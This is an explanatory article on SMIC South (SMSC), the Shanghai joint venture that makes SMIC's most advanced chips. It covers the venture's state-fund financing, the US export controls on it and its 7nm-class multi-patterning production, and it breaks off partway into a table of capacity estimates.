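# SMIC South (SMSC): the Shanghai company that runs SMIC's most advanced chip production

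## What SMSC is and how the 2018 joint venture was set up

Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation (SMSC) makes the most advanced chips for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China. SMIC picks most of SMSC's directors and runs its plant but holds only about two fifths of its capital. Funds and companies of the Chinese state and the city of Shanghai hold the rest.

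SMSC's plant is in Shanghai, which is not usually considered part of South China. SMIC's profile on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website places its "effectively controlled joint-venture 300mm fab for advanced nodes" there (a fab is a chip factory). SMSC's Chinese name, 中芯南方, means "SMIC South". It probably pairs with the name of an older joint venture in Beijing, Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC), since Shanghai is south of Beijing. SMIC also has a site in Shenzhen, which is in South China. In November 2016, SMIC (2016) announced a production line there, describing it as the region's first for 12-inch wafers.

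SMSC is the largest of SMIC's manufacturing subsidiaries by registered capital, the amount that a Chinese company's shareholders have formally subscribed. Each shareholder's portion determines its percentage stake. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* gives $10.08 billion for SMSC and $5.5 billion for the next largest manufacturing subsidiary. Registered capital does not measure how much a plant produces.

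SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A customer designs a chip according to SMIC's design rules, and SMIC makes a small trial batch. If the samples work, SMIC moves to risk production, where engineers raise the yield (the share of chips that work) before mass production begins. SMIC makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 8 or 12 inches across. Foundries state their capacity in wafers per month. SMIC's *Announcement of 2024 Annual Results* (2025) counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, the ratio of their areas, and gives the whole group's capacity as 948,000 8-inch equivalents a month. SMSC's founders aimed for 35,000 12-inch wafers a month, or about 8% of the group's total.

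SMSC matters more for how advanced its chips are than for how many it can make. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a number of nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, though the number stopped matching any real length on the chip long ago. In early 2018 SMIC offered nodes from 350 nanometres down to 28. It intended SMSC for 14 nanometres and below, where the transistor changes from a flat shape to one called a FinFET. In a flat transistor, current runs through a channel in the surface of the silicon, and a gate on top switches it on and off. As the channel gets shorter, the gate controls the current less well, and some leaks through even when the transistor is off. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around it, which restores control. Making FinFETs requires new production steps and new machines, and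 machines made up nearly all of SMSC's cost.

### The agreements of January 2018

On 13 October 2016, SMIC broke ground on a new 12-inch fab in Shanghai, with what it called strong support from the industry ministry and the city government (SMIC, 2016). The announcement does not name SMSC, but the fab is presumably SMSC's, because SMIC founded that company seven weeks later, on 1 December.

Most of the public detail on the joint venture comes from one document, SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transactions in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2018), a circular sent to shareholders in March 2018 ahead of a vote. SMSC then had $210 million of registered capital, all of it from two wholly owned SMIC subsidiaries, SMIC Shanghai and SMIC Holdings. At the end of 2017 it had $209.0 million in assets, mainly cash and sums due from other SMIC companies. It had no fixed assets and had lost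 $115,240 that year. Anything SMIC had built on the site by then was apparently on another company's books.

On 30 January 2018 the two SMIC subsidiaries signed a joint venture agreement and a capital contribution agreement with two government-backed investors, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (widely known as the Big Fund) and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Shanghai IC Fund). The agreements raised SMSC's registered capital to $3.5 billion.

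| Shareholder | Already paid in | New cash | Total | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Holdings | $55m | $1,543.5m | $1,598.5m | 45.67% |
| SMIC Shanghai | $155m | none | $155m | 4.43% |
| Big Fund | none | $946.5m | $946.5m | 27.04% |
| Shanghai IC Fund | none | $800m | $800m | 22.86% |
| Total | $210m | $3,290m | $3,500m | 100% |

The two SMIC subsidiaries together kept 50.1% of SMSC. All the investors paid the same price, $1 for each $1 of registered capital. This was close to book value, since SMSC had $202.8 million of net assets and $210 million of registered capital. SMIC's directors wrote that the price also reflected SMSC's prospects, but that is hard to see, because the funds paid no premium for SMIC's know-how.

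The money was to arrive in three instalments: 30% by the end of June 2018, another 30% by the end of that year and 40% by the end of June 2019. Before the Big Fund paid its part, the Shanghai authorities had to approve, in writing, a subsidy to SMSC lasting at least five years and worth at least 4% of the Big Fund's contribution each year. That minimum was about $38 million a year, or $189 million over five years. The city would in effect pay towards the plant twice, because its own fund was also buying a stake. The Big Fund could keep its money without breaching the contract if the approval did not come by 25 August 2019 or if the fund's investment period ran out.

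SMIC's *关于订立中芯南方新合资合同及新增资扩股协议暨关联交易的公告* (2025), which announced a later capital increase, states that SMSC had $3.5 billion in registered capital before its 2020 expansion and that the shareholders had since paid in all the capital they had subscribed.

SMIC kept control of SMSC. Under the 2018 terms, it appointed three of the five directors and nominated the chairman, while each fund appointed one director. The Big Fund chose the head of the three-member supervisory board, and the Shanghai IC Fund and the employees each had one of the other seats. SMIC alone managed daily operations. With some exceptions, a shareholder had to offer its stake to the others before selling to an outsider. Each shareholder also had the right to contribute a proportionate share of any new capital.

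The two funds paid about $1.75 billion to SMSC itself. SMIC received nothing and put in another $1.54 billion of its own. Its stake fell from 100% to 50.1% only because SMSC's total capital grew faster than SMIC's part of it. Hong Kong's listing rules class this as a "deemed disposal", since the parent ends up with a smaller share of the subsidiary. SMIC expected to book neither a gain nor a loss on it. Some press accounts called the deal a sale. *Government Cash Fires Up Chinese Chipmaker's New Plant*, by Yang for the business outlet Caixin, reported that SMIC would sell the funds a non-controlling stake for about $1.75 billion. The percentages are right, but if SMIC had sold 49.9% of its existing holding, it would have received the $1.75 billion and SMSC would still have had only its original $210 million.

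### Who stands behind the two funds

The Chinese state set up the Big Fund in September 2014 to develop the domestic chip industry. The fund buys stakes mostly in chip manufacturers, but also in designers, packaging firms and suppliers of equipment and materials. SMIC's 2018 circular named several of the fund's investors, including China National Tobacco and China Mobile, but not the largest, the Ministry of Finance. A fuller list that SMIC published in December 2025 shows the ministry with 36.47%, the investment arm of China Development Bank with 22.29%, China National Tobacco with 11.14% and a Beijing development company with 10.13%.

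Two more phases of the Big Fund, each a separate company, followed the 2018 deal. The second phase dates from October 2019 and has 28 investors, many of them provincial and city companies. The third phase dates from May 2024, and TechNode put its capital at RMB 344 billion ($47.5 billion). Five large state banks own about 31% of the third phase. The finance ministry is the biggest shareholder in both later phases, though its stakes (11.02% and 17.44%) are much smaller than in the first.

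The Shanghai IC Fund was set up in December 2016, the same month as SMSC, and focuses mainly on chip manufacturing. A city-owned venture capital company holds 30.70% of it, the asset manager of the insurer China Life holds 30.26%, and the Big Fund holds 10.53%. A second phase, with mostly Shanghai investors, followed in May 2020. These funds are state-led because most of their shareholders are public bodies and state companies, but none counts as a subsidiary of its largest shareholder, so no single ministry or city office formally owns them.

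The Big Fund also owned part of SMIC itself. In February 2015 SMIC (2015) announced that the fund would buy 4.7 billion new SMIC shares and gain the right to nominate a director. By February 2018 it owned 15.05% of SMIC. The fund therefore had an economic interest of about 37% in SMSC, made up of its direct 27% stake and its portions of the stakes held by SMIC and the Shanghai IC Fund.

Because of that overlap, the Hong Kong exchange's rules treated the deal as a connected transaction. The Big Fund could not vote on it, and SMIC had to hire an independent adviser for the other shareholders. The adviser, Messis Capital, found the terms fair. Its opinion deserves only moderate weight, because Messis had taken seven other assignments of this kind from SMIC in the previous two years and relied on SMIC's information without checking it independently. Messis did disagree with the directors that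 the deal was in the ordinary course of business, and called it a strategic action instead.

### Why share a plant

SMIC justified the joint venture to its shareholders by saying that backing from the government funds would let it introduce advanced processes and products sooner and spend less of its own cash.

The second reason is easy to believe, because the partners expected SMSC to need $10.24 billion in all. A feasibility study by an outside consultant, which Messis read, attributed more than 95% of that to buying and installing equipment. SMIC's *招股意向书* (2020), the prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, gives a somewhat lower cost of $9.06 billion for a 14-nanometre line of the same planned size, with equipment making up 81%. Either sum was very large for SMIC, whose revenue in the first half of 2016 was a record $1.32 billion. In December 2017 SMIC sold shares and convertible bonds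 together, in what it described as the largest such issue by a technology company in Hong Kong, and raised about $1 billion, a tenth of what SMSC was expected to need.

The joint venture gave SMIC control of a $10.24 billion project for a commitment of $1.75 billion. The four shareholders together committed only $3.5 billion. The other $6.74 billion was to come from SMSC's own cash flow, loans or further contributions that nobody had promised.

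SMSC also faces depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a machine over its working life. SMIC writes off its production equipment in equal amounts over five to ten years, starting when the equipment is ready for use, whether or not there are orders to fill it. Based on the feasibility study's figures, a finished SMSC would record roughly $1 billion to $1.9 billion of depreciation a year, between a third and three quarters of SMIC's revenue at its 2016 pace. A new fab can therefore lose money for years even when its machines work well. In 2020 SMIC warned investors that it expected to start moving SMSC's RMB 10.5 billion of unfinished construction into depreciable assets in the second half of that year, and that SMSC might make large losses as a result.

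Partners soften such losses for SMIC's shareholders by bearing part of them. Since SMIC controls SMSC, it includes all of SMSC's revenue and costs, including depreciation, in the group accounts. It then divides the resulting profit or loss between its own shareholders and the outside owners of its subsidiaries, called non-controlling interests. Under the 2018 ownership stakes, a $100 million loss at SMSC would have cost SMIC's shareholders $50.1 million and the two funds $49.9 million. SMIC was already sharing losses with outside owners before either fund was due to pay anything into SMSC. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, it forecast that these owners would bear $15 million to $17 million of losses in the following quarter.

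In its January 2018 announcement, as quoted by Yang, SMIC promised relief from both cash investment and "depreciation cost". In the March circular, it mentioned only the cash. The circular is more accurate, because the depreciation stays in the group's costs and the funds only absorb part of the loss it causes.

The partners had their own motives. Messis cited figures from SEMI, the chip equipment makers' association, showing that China produced $13.2 billion of integrated circuits in 2015 but needed about $104 billion worth. A fund set up to close that gap can accept a decade of low returns more easily than investors who buy SMIC's shares in Hong Kong.

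### What SMIC gave up

SMSC's profits are divided in the same way as its losses, so SMIC gave up almost half of whatever SMSC might earn. According to the 2020 prospectus, SMSC can pay a dividend only if at least two thirds of its directors approve, and the directors appointed by the other shareholders must also agree. SMIC's three directors out of five make up only 60% of the board, so although SMIC runs the plant, it cannot collect dividends from it without its partners' consent. This matters because the listed company is a Cayman Islands holding company that relies in large part on dividends from its operating subsidiaries to pay its own dividends and debts. SMIC listed the restriction as a risk to investors, along with a milder one at SMNC.

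SMIC also faces future capital calls. Each time SMSC needs more equity, SMIC must either contribute its proportionate share or let its stake shrink, and it has since let the stake fall below half. SMIC still counts SMSC as a subsidiary because it appoints a majority of the directors, who can veto certain major decisions.

SMIC can buy out such partners. Its *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), published in May 2026, sets out a plan to acquire the outside stakes in SMNC, the Beijing venture. SMIC is paying the five sellers, including the Big Fund, in new SMIC shares.

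## The 2020 expansion, the 14nm line and the US restrictions

By June 2020 SMSC's shareholders had paid in all of the $3.5 billion they had promised in 2018, and the plant had enough machines to make 6,000 14nm wafers a month, about a sixth of what its founders had planned. SMIC wanted to reach 15,000 by the end of the year. It had begun negotiating a second round of capital with the state funds in March, and they signed an agreement on 15 May. In December the US government put SMSC on a list of organisations that American suppliers cannot sell to without a licence.

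### The capital round of May 2020

SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020), the circular for the shareholder vote that June, sets out the terms of the capital increase. The agreements added $3 billion to SMSC's registered capital. Half came from the second phase of the Big Fund, and SMIC and the second phase of the Shanghai IC Fund each contributed a quarter. The first phases of both funds gave up their right to subscribe. Within SMIC, SMIC Holdings bought SMIC Shanghai's stake in SMSC for $155 million, the amount SMIC Shanghai had originally paid in.

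| Shareholder | Already paid in | New cash | Stake before | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Holdings | $1,753.5m | $750m | 50.1% | 38.515% |
| Big Fund, first phase | $946.5m | none | 27.04% | 14.562% |
| Big Fund, second phase | none | $1,500m | none | 23.077% |
| Shanghai IC Fund, first phase | $800m | none | 22.86% | 12.308% |
| Shanghai IC Fund, second phase | none | $750m | none | 11.538% |
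| Total | $3,500m | $3,000m | 100% | 100% |

SMIC could have kept its majority by contributing its full 50.1% share of the new capital, about $1.5 billion, but it contributed half that amount. It saved roughly $750 million and still appointed four of SMSC's seven directors. The two phases of the Big Fund now together held 37.6%, less than one percentage point below SMIC's stake.

SMIC treated the second-phase funds as independent of the first-phase ones, which matters under Hong Kong's rules on deals with connected parties. The legal basis is that no common shareholder controls both phases of the Big Fund and each phase keeps its own accounts. But the same firm, Sino IC Capital, manages both, and 11 investors own shares in both. For most practical purposes, it seems safer to treat the two phases as one state investor.

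The investors paid $1 for each $1 of registered capital, the same price as in 2018. SMSC's net assets at the end of 2019 were $3,393.2 million, or about 97 cents for each $1 of registered capital. The investors had until 31 December 2020 to pay, and they all appear to have done so. The 2019 net assets plus $3 billion of new capital, minus SMSC's 2020 loss of $250.8 million, equal $6,142.4 million, exactly the year-end figure in SMIC's *Annual Report 2020*.

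### Project SN1 and the price of a wafer

That same summer, SMIC sold shares in Shanghai for the first time. In its prospectus, SMIC planned to raise RMB 20 billion and set aside RMB 8 billion of it (about $1.1 billion) for "SN1", SMSC's 12-inch line for 14nm chips and below, with a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month. SN1's total cost of $9.059 billion equals the total investment in the May 2020 joint venture agreement.

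The RMB 8 billion therefore covers part of that cost. Registered capital of $6.5 billion covers 72% of the total, and SMSC was to borrow the remaining $2.56 billion from banks, other lenders or its own shareholders.

Dividing $9.059 billion by 35,000 gives about $259,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, of which about $209,000 is for buying and installing equipment. At the average rate, the first 15,000 wafers of capacity would cost $3.9 billion and the remaining 20,000 another $5.2 billion. Spending looks broadly consistent with this, if a little lower. SMSC had used more than $1 billion by the end of 2019, and SMIC expected it to use about $2 billion more in 2020.

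More advanced chips need more production steps, and a wafer often goes through the same type of machine several times, so a set of machines that can process 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm will process fewer at a more advanced node. The target covers "14 nanometer and below" with no breakdown by node, so the $259,000 average is a planning figure for an unknown mix of products.

SMIC aimed for 15,000 by the end of 2020 and then a gradual increase "depending on the market demand". It did not promise a date for reaching the full 35,000.

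### Installed capacity and actual output

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a plant's machines could process in a month. Actual output can be far lower in a plant that has not yet reached full mass production.

SMSC completed its building at the end of 2018. SMIC says it began mass-producing 14nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2019, four years after the industry leader reached the 16nm and 14nm generation. According to the prospectus, 14nm chips brought in RMB 57 million (roughly $8 million) in 2019, only about 0.3% of SMIC's foundry revenue. SMSC's entire revenue that year was about $9 million, so it probably made almost all of these first chips.

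SMIC's 2020 annual report gives a different date, stating that the company's Shanghai joint-venture fab began mass production in June 2020. SMIC does not reconcile the two dates. The later one appears in an explanation of start-up expenses, so it may mark when SMIC stopped accounting for the fab as a plant in preparation. If so, SMSC sold chips for about half a year before it officially entered mass production.

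Little is known about who bought the chips. In the circular, SMIC listed phones, cars, cloud computing and connected devices as uses, and 5G phones, high-speed railways and electricity grids as sources of future demand, but it did not name customers.

In the annual report, published in March 2021, SMIC's chairman wrote that the company had reached its target of 15,000 wafers of installed FinFET capacity. He gave this number for SMIC as a whole and did not mention SMSC, so SMSC's share is uncertain. The wafer size is also uncertain. The report counts wafers in 8-inch equivalents unless it specifies otherwise, and on that basis 15,000 would mean only about 6,700 12-inch wafers, hardly more than SMSC already had in June.

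The second doubt is probably unfounded. The chairman described 15,000 as a target reached "as planned", and the only matching plan is the one in the circular, which concerned SMSC's 12-inch fab. This also makes it likely that all or nearly all of the capacity was SMSC's, particularly as SMIC had told shareholders that it planned for SMSC to concentrate on 14nm and below. This is still an inference, since other SMIC sites could have had some FinFET machines for development work.

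Output was clearly lower. SMSC's revenue in 2020 was $139.2 million. SMIC's average revenue that year was $686 per 8-inch equivalent, or about $1,540 per 12-inch wafer. At that price, SMSC would have sold about 90,000 wafers, or 7,500 a month. But 14nm wafers surely sell for well above SMIC's average, which includes chips made with 20-year-old technology. If they sold for three times as much, SMSC would have sold only 2,500 a month. Some gap is natural because capacity grew during the year, and revenue is an imperfect measure of production. Still, the 15,000 figure is a poor guide to how many chips the plant produced in 2020.

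### The first US measures

The first restriction of 2020 came in May, the month of the capital round, when the US Commerce Department began requiring foundries that used certain American equipment to get a licence before making chips for certain customers. It tightened the rules in August. SMIC did not name the customers in its filings, but the main target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. SMSC could still buy machines but risked losing orders for the chips it would make on them.

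In September the department told American companies by letter that equipment sold to SMIC carried an "unacceptable risk" of military use, and that suppliers of certain items would need individual licences. *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*, a Reuters report carried by Fox Business, describes this as a change of policy, because the department had told applicants earlier in the year that they needed no such licence. On 3 December the Defense Department added SMIC to a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military. The listing restricted American investors from trading SMIC's securities but did not affect equipment sales.

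On 18 December, the Commerce Department added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), gives SMSC its own entry, with "SMIC South" as one of its four aliases. The stated grounds are China's policy of merging military and civilian industry, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies in the Chinese military sector.

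From that date, anyone selling SMSC an item under US export jurisdiction needed a licence. This covers American goods and also some foreign goods that contain American parts or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorted applications into two groups:

- For items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, it would presume denial. The rule mentions extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength.
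- For everything else, it would decide case by case.

The rule set the same terms for all eleven companies, but in practice it would affect SMSC most, because only SMSC had a large line close to the 10nm threshold.

The word "uniquely" excludes most equipment. An EUV machine clearly qualifies, because a plant that makes only older chips has little use for one. But the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print 14nm chips also print 28nm ones, and engineers can use them for features finer than 14nm by exposing a wafer several times. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe such a machine as suitable for many nodes. The 14nm line was above the threshold, so SMSC could go on equipping it if the US granted the licences.

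In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote that he had warned in December 2020 about the wording of the restrictions. He cited data his committee released in 2021, which showed that over six months the Bureau of Industry and Security approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1% of licence applications.

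The $40 billion is the value of the sales that the approved licences allowed, and SMIC could not have bought anything like that much. Its purchases from all suppliers in 2020 came to about $8.7 billion, judging by the shares it disclosed for its largest ones. The $40 billion also covers the whole company, with no separate number for SMSC. The low rate of denial is more informative, although companies may not have applied for items they expected the Bureau to refuse.

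SMIC changed its spending. It planned $4.3 billion of capital expenditure for 2021, most of it for plants that do not make FinFETs, and warned that equipment would take longer to arrive. It did not attribute the shift to the Entity List, and SMSC had just completed a planned stage of its expansion. But two years earlier, SMIC had presented advanced chips as the area where it most needed to grow.

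### Controls on the plant itself

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau issued the first in a series of rules on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The rule applies to factories according to what they make, so it covers SMSC without naming it. It applies to plants in China that make logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below, or with FinFETs, and licence applications for Chinese-owned plants face a presumption of denial. It also limits the help that American citizens and companies can give such plants, even when the goods involved are not American.

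This closed the gap left by the word "uniquely" in the 2020 entry. Exports of versatile machines to SMSC had been reviewed case by case under that entry, but the 2022 rule made refusal likely because of the plant they were going to. This part of the rule didn't cover SMIC's plants for older chips, because they made nothing below the threshold.

Some deliveries to SMSC continued after the rule. In February 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of letters to American suppliers in late 2023, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. According to the version in The Japan Times (2024), the department acted after the plant made an advanced chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Many companies had already stopped selling to SMSC, but the letters halted shipments of millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one supplier, Entegris.

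Entegris confirmed part of this. It told Reuters that it had made its shipments under a valid licence and stopped when the letters came, according to South China Morning Post's *US targets China’s top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. Inquirer's *US targets China's top chipmaking plant* says Reuters found no evidence that the company had broken any law. These are three printings of one report, and its account of the letters rests on anonymous sources, but Entegris's statement makes the central claim credible. It also means that SMSC was still receiving some American supplies legally a year after the October rule.

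The sums were small next to the $7.3 billion that SMIC planned to spend on SN1's equipment. But a plant can use a lithography machine for many years, while it needs chemicals, filters and spare parts all the time. The letters could therefore disrupt a line that already had every machine it needed, although SMSC could still use its stocks or buy from suppliers outside US jurisdiction.

### The wafer bridge and Footnote 5

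The rule depends on which building an item is for. In his letter of November 2024, McCaul complained that the Bureau could refuse an item for SMSC and approve the same item for another SMIC plant connected to it by a "wafer bridge", a passage that carries wafers between two factories so that one batch can use machines in both. His source for the bridge was the research firm SemiAnalysis.

McCaul overstated the case when he wrote that the rest of SMIC faced "little to no restrictions". The 2020 entries for SMIC's other listed companies still required licences for everything, with the presumption of denial for equipment unique to 10nm and below. He was right on the narrower point that, for ordinary machines, the licensing outcome depended on the delivery address, and Washington had few ways to check where a machine went after delivery.

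He also called SMSC's progress to 7nm-class chips a "smoking gun" for violations of export law. It is weaker evidence than that, because a plant can make advanced chips from a legal stockpile, and he suggested in the same letter that the Bureau had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. He asked the Bureau to inspect all of SMIC's factories, including SMSC's, and to pause SMIC's licences if China refused.

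A month later, on 2 December 2024, the Bureau extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment and created a new Entity List marking, Footnote 5, for companies involved in advanced chipmaking. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts 16 companies with the marking, including certain SMIC affiliates. SMSC is probably one of these affiliates, since it best fits the footnote's purpose.

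Footnote 5 relies on a foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing to goods made outside the United States with American technology. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* describes two such rules in the December package, one for certain advanced chipmaking equipment and one for the companies under Footnote 5. Suppliers had to comply with the Footnote 5 provisions from 31 December, according to Holland & Knight (2024). A toolmaker in a third country could now need an American licence to supply a Footnote 5 company, even if it had never shipped anything from the United States. The Bureau exempted equipment from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have large toolmakers and their own export controls. SMSC's access to Japanese and Dutch machines depends mainly on those two countries' governments.

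The Commerce Department has since used supplier letters against another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reports that the department ordered equipment companies to stop some deliveries to Hua Hong. Reuters's sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai, while SMIC was still the only company in China able to make 7nm chips. If the letters work, they will delay SMSC's first domestic competitor at 7nm without restricting SMSC itself.

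## SMSC's part in 7nm-class chip production

SMSC's plant opened as a 14nm line. Export restrictions have kept SMIC from buying the EUV machines that other companies use for their most advanced chips, but since 2021 it has sold 7nm-class chips, which are about as dense as other makers' 7nm products. Analysts generally assume that SMSC makes them, which is reasonable, though the evidence is circumstantial.

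### Printing fine lines with DUV light

A lithography machine projects a pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and etching then carves the pattern into the layer below. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and EUV light 13.5, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. A pattern's pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. A DUV machine can print a pitch of about 80 nanometres in one exposure, but the densest layers of a 7nm-class chip need half that or less.

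Multi-patterning gets around the limit by building one dense layer in several rounds. In the simplest version, engineers divide the lines between two masks. They print and etch every other line, coat the wafer again, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure must place these lines almost exactly in the middle of the gaps, because a misplaced line can touch its neighbour. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the machines that the Dutch toolmaker ASML is allowed to sell to China align a wafer to within 1.5 nanometres at best, while its better machines are accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

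To make the finest lines, engineers print lines at a wide pitch, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process quarters the original pitch. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, inferred that SMIC prints its transistor fins at a pitch of 128 nanometres and reaches 32 nanometres this way. The printed lines set the position of the walls, which removes part of the alignment problem. But the walls form long unbroken lines, and cutting those into circuits takes further exposures.

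A plant with DUV machines for 14nm therefore already has the most important tools for 7nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, also made its first 7nm generation without EUV. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV model that could still be shipped to certain SMIC plants, can handle 7nm-class chips.

The repeated rounds of multi-patterning raise costs, reduce the number of wafers a plant can finish in a month, and add steps at which a chip can be ruined. Huawei has still put the resulting chips in its phones. In an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng said the longer production time and higher cost made multi-patterning better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer goods.

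### N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC uses the names N+1, N+2 and N+3, rather than nanometre figures, for its processes after 14nm. Outsiders date each process by the products that contain chips made with it.

The earliest known N+1 product is a cryptocurrency-mining chip designed by MinerVa. MinerVa said production began in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. The chip measures only 19.3 square millimetres, and each mining machine holds 360 of them. Its small size makes it an easier first product, since a smaller chip is less likely to contain a defect.

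N+2 appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The phone reportedly led Washington to halt more supplies to SMIC's most advanced plant. Huawei stayed on N+2 for the next two Kirin generations, the 9010 and 9020, then moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established the use of N+3 from a teardown that December.

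In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights called N+3 "substantially less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He disagreed with some people in the industry who describe it as a 5nm-like process, and more detailed measurements published since then support him.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner used an electron microscope to compare slices of the Kirin 9030 with slices of the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7nm process.

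| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

N+3 is 5% denser than N6. The gate pitch is the same, so the difference comes entirely from N+3's shorter standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build circuits. The shorter cell requires SMIC to use quadruple patterning on the lowest wires, where TSMC needs only double patterning. The density figures are calculated from the dimensions of two typical circuits, not from counts of the transistors on either chip, and the smallest dimensions come from only a handful of cuts, so a 5% difference is best treated as a tie.

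The 32.5-nanometre pitch attracted the most attention because Intel's newest laptop processors, made on its 18A process, have a 36-nanometre pitch. Ahmad and Wagner call the comparison cherry-picked. N+3 is 38% behind 18A in overall density. Shilov (2026) included that caveat when he covered the teardown in July in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

Huawei's chip does much worse on speed and power than on density. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on integer calculations than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Not all of this gap is due to SMIC, because Apple uses newer TSMC processes and also designs better cores. The teardown has no speed test of similar cores on N+3 and N6, so it cannot show how much efficiency SMIC loses against a process of the same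 density.

The Kirin 9030 is about the same size as its predecessor, the 9020, at roughly 140 square millimetres, but it has an extra processor core and larger memory caches, and its graphics run 70% to 79% faster in two benchmarks. Overall, the Pro version performs like an Android flagship from three years earlier.

SMIC can probably develop at least one more process generation without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a hypothetical N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5nm generation, though one or two more layers would need quadruple patterning.

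### Which plant makes the chips

A teardown can show that a chip was made with SMIC's process, but not which plant made it. Outsiders depend on analysts, anonymous sources and the history of SMIC's factories to identify the plant.

Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) describes SMSC as "the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7nm process", and McCaul treated it the same way in his 2024 letter. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand* cites sources who place the 7nm-like work in Shanghai but don't name a subsidiary. At the end of 2020 SMSC probably had all or nearly all of SMIC's FinFET capacity, and MinerVa's chip went into production about seven months later, so it is hard to see where else SMIC could have made the chip in volume.

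SMIC's own reports give little information about SMSC's part in 7nm-class production. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists seven development projects in progress, of which two are at 28nm and none is at a smaller node. It attributes strong demand to "AI peripheral chips", which work alongside AI processors. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 co-chief executive Zhao Haijun gave power and analogue chips, specialty memory and controllers as examples of AI-related products. He did not mention the AI processors themselves.

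The list of projects in these documents is a poor guide to what SMIC makes. The documents give no sign that SMIC is interested in anything below 28nm, yet Huawei sells phones with N+3 chips, so SMSC's absence from the list proves nothing. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC avoids describing any of its facilities as "advanced". SMIC's stock exchange profile does use the word for the Shanghai joint venture, but the profile may predate that practice.

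SMSC is probably no longer SMIC's only site for 7nm-class production. Three people told Nikkei Asia that Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's other co-chief executive, had advised on repeating the Shanghai approach at the company's Beijing plants. They did not say how much those plants produce.

There may be a second plant in Shanghai. Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* reproduces a table by the market research firm TrendForce, apparently from about 2023. The table lists SN1, SMSC's original line, at 15,000 wafers a month out of a planned 35,000, and SN2, a plant under construction, with another 35,000 planned. SN2's name suggests that it also belongs to SMSC, but the table lists it under SMIC without naming a subsidiary. The 15,000 figure for SN1 matches the one SMIC announced for its FinFET capacity at the end of 2020, so TrendForce may not have had anything newer.

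If the wafer bridge McCaul described exists, a single wafer may pass through two factories. SMSC very likely started SMIC's 7nm-class production, but its share of that production today is unknown.

### Estimates of capacity

Published figures for 7nm-class capacity differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they cover different things. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026 but, unlike the other estimates, gives no capacity figure.

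| Source | Date | Scope | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evertiq | about 2023 | SN1 only | 15,000, with 35,000 planned |
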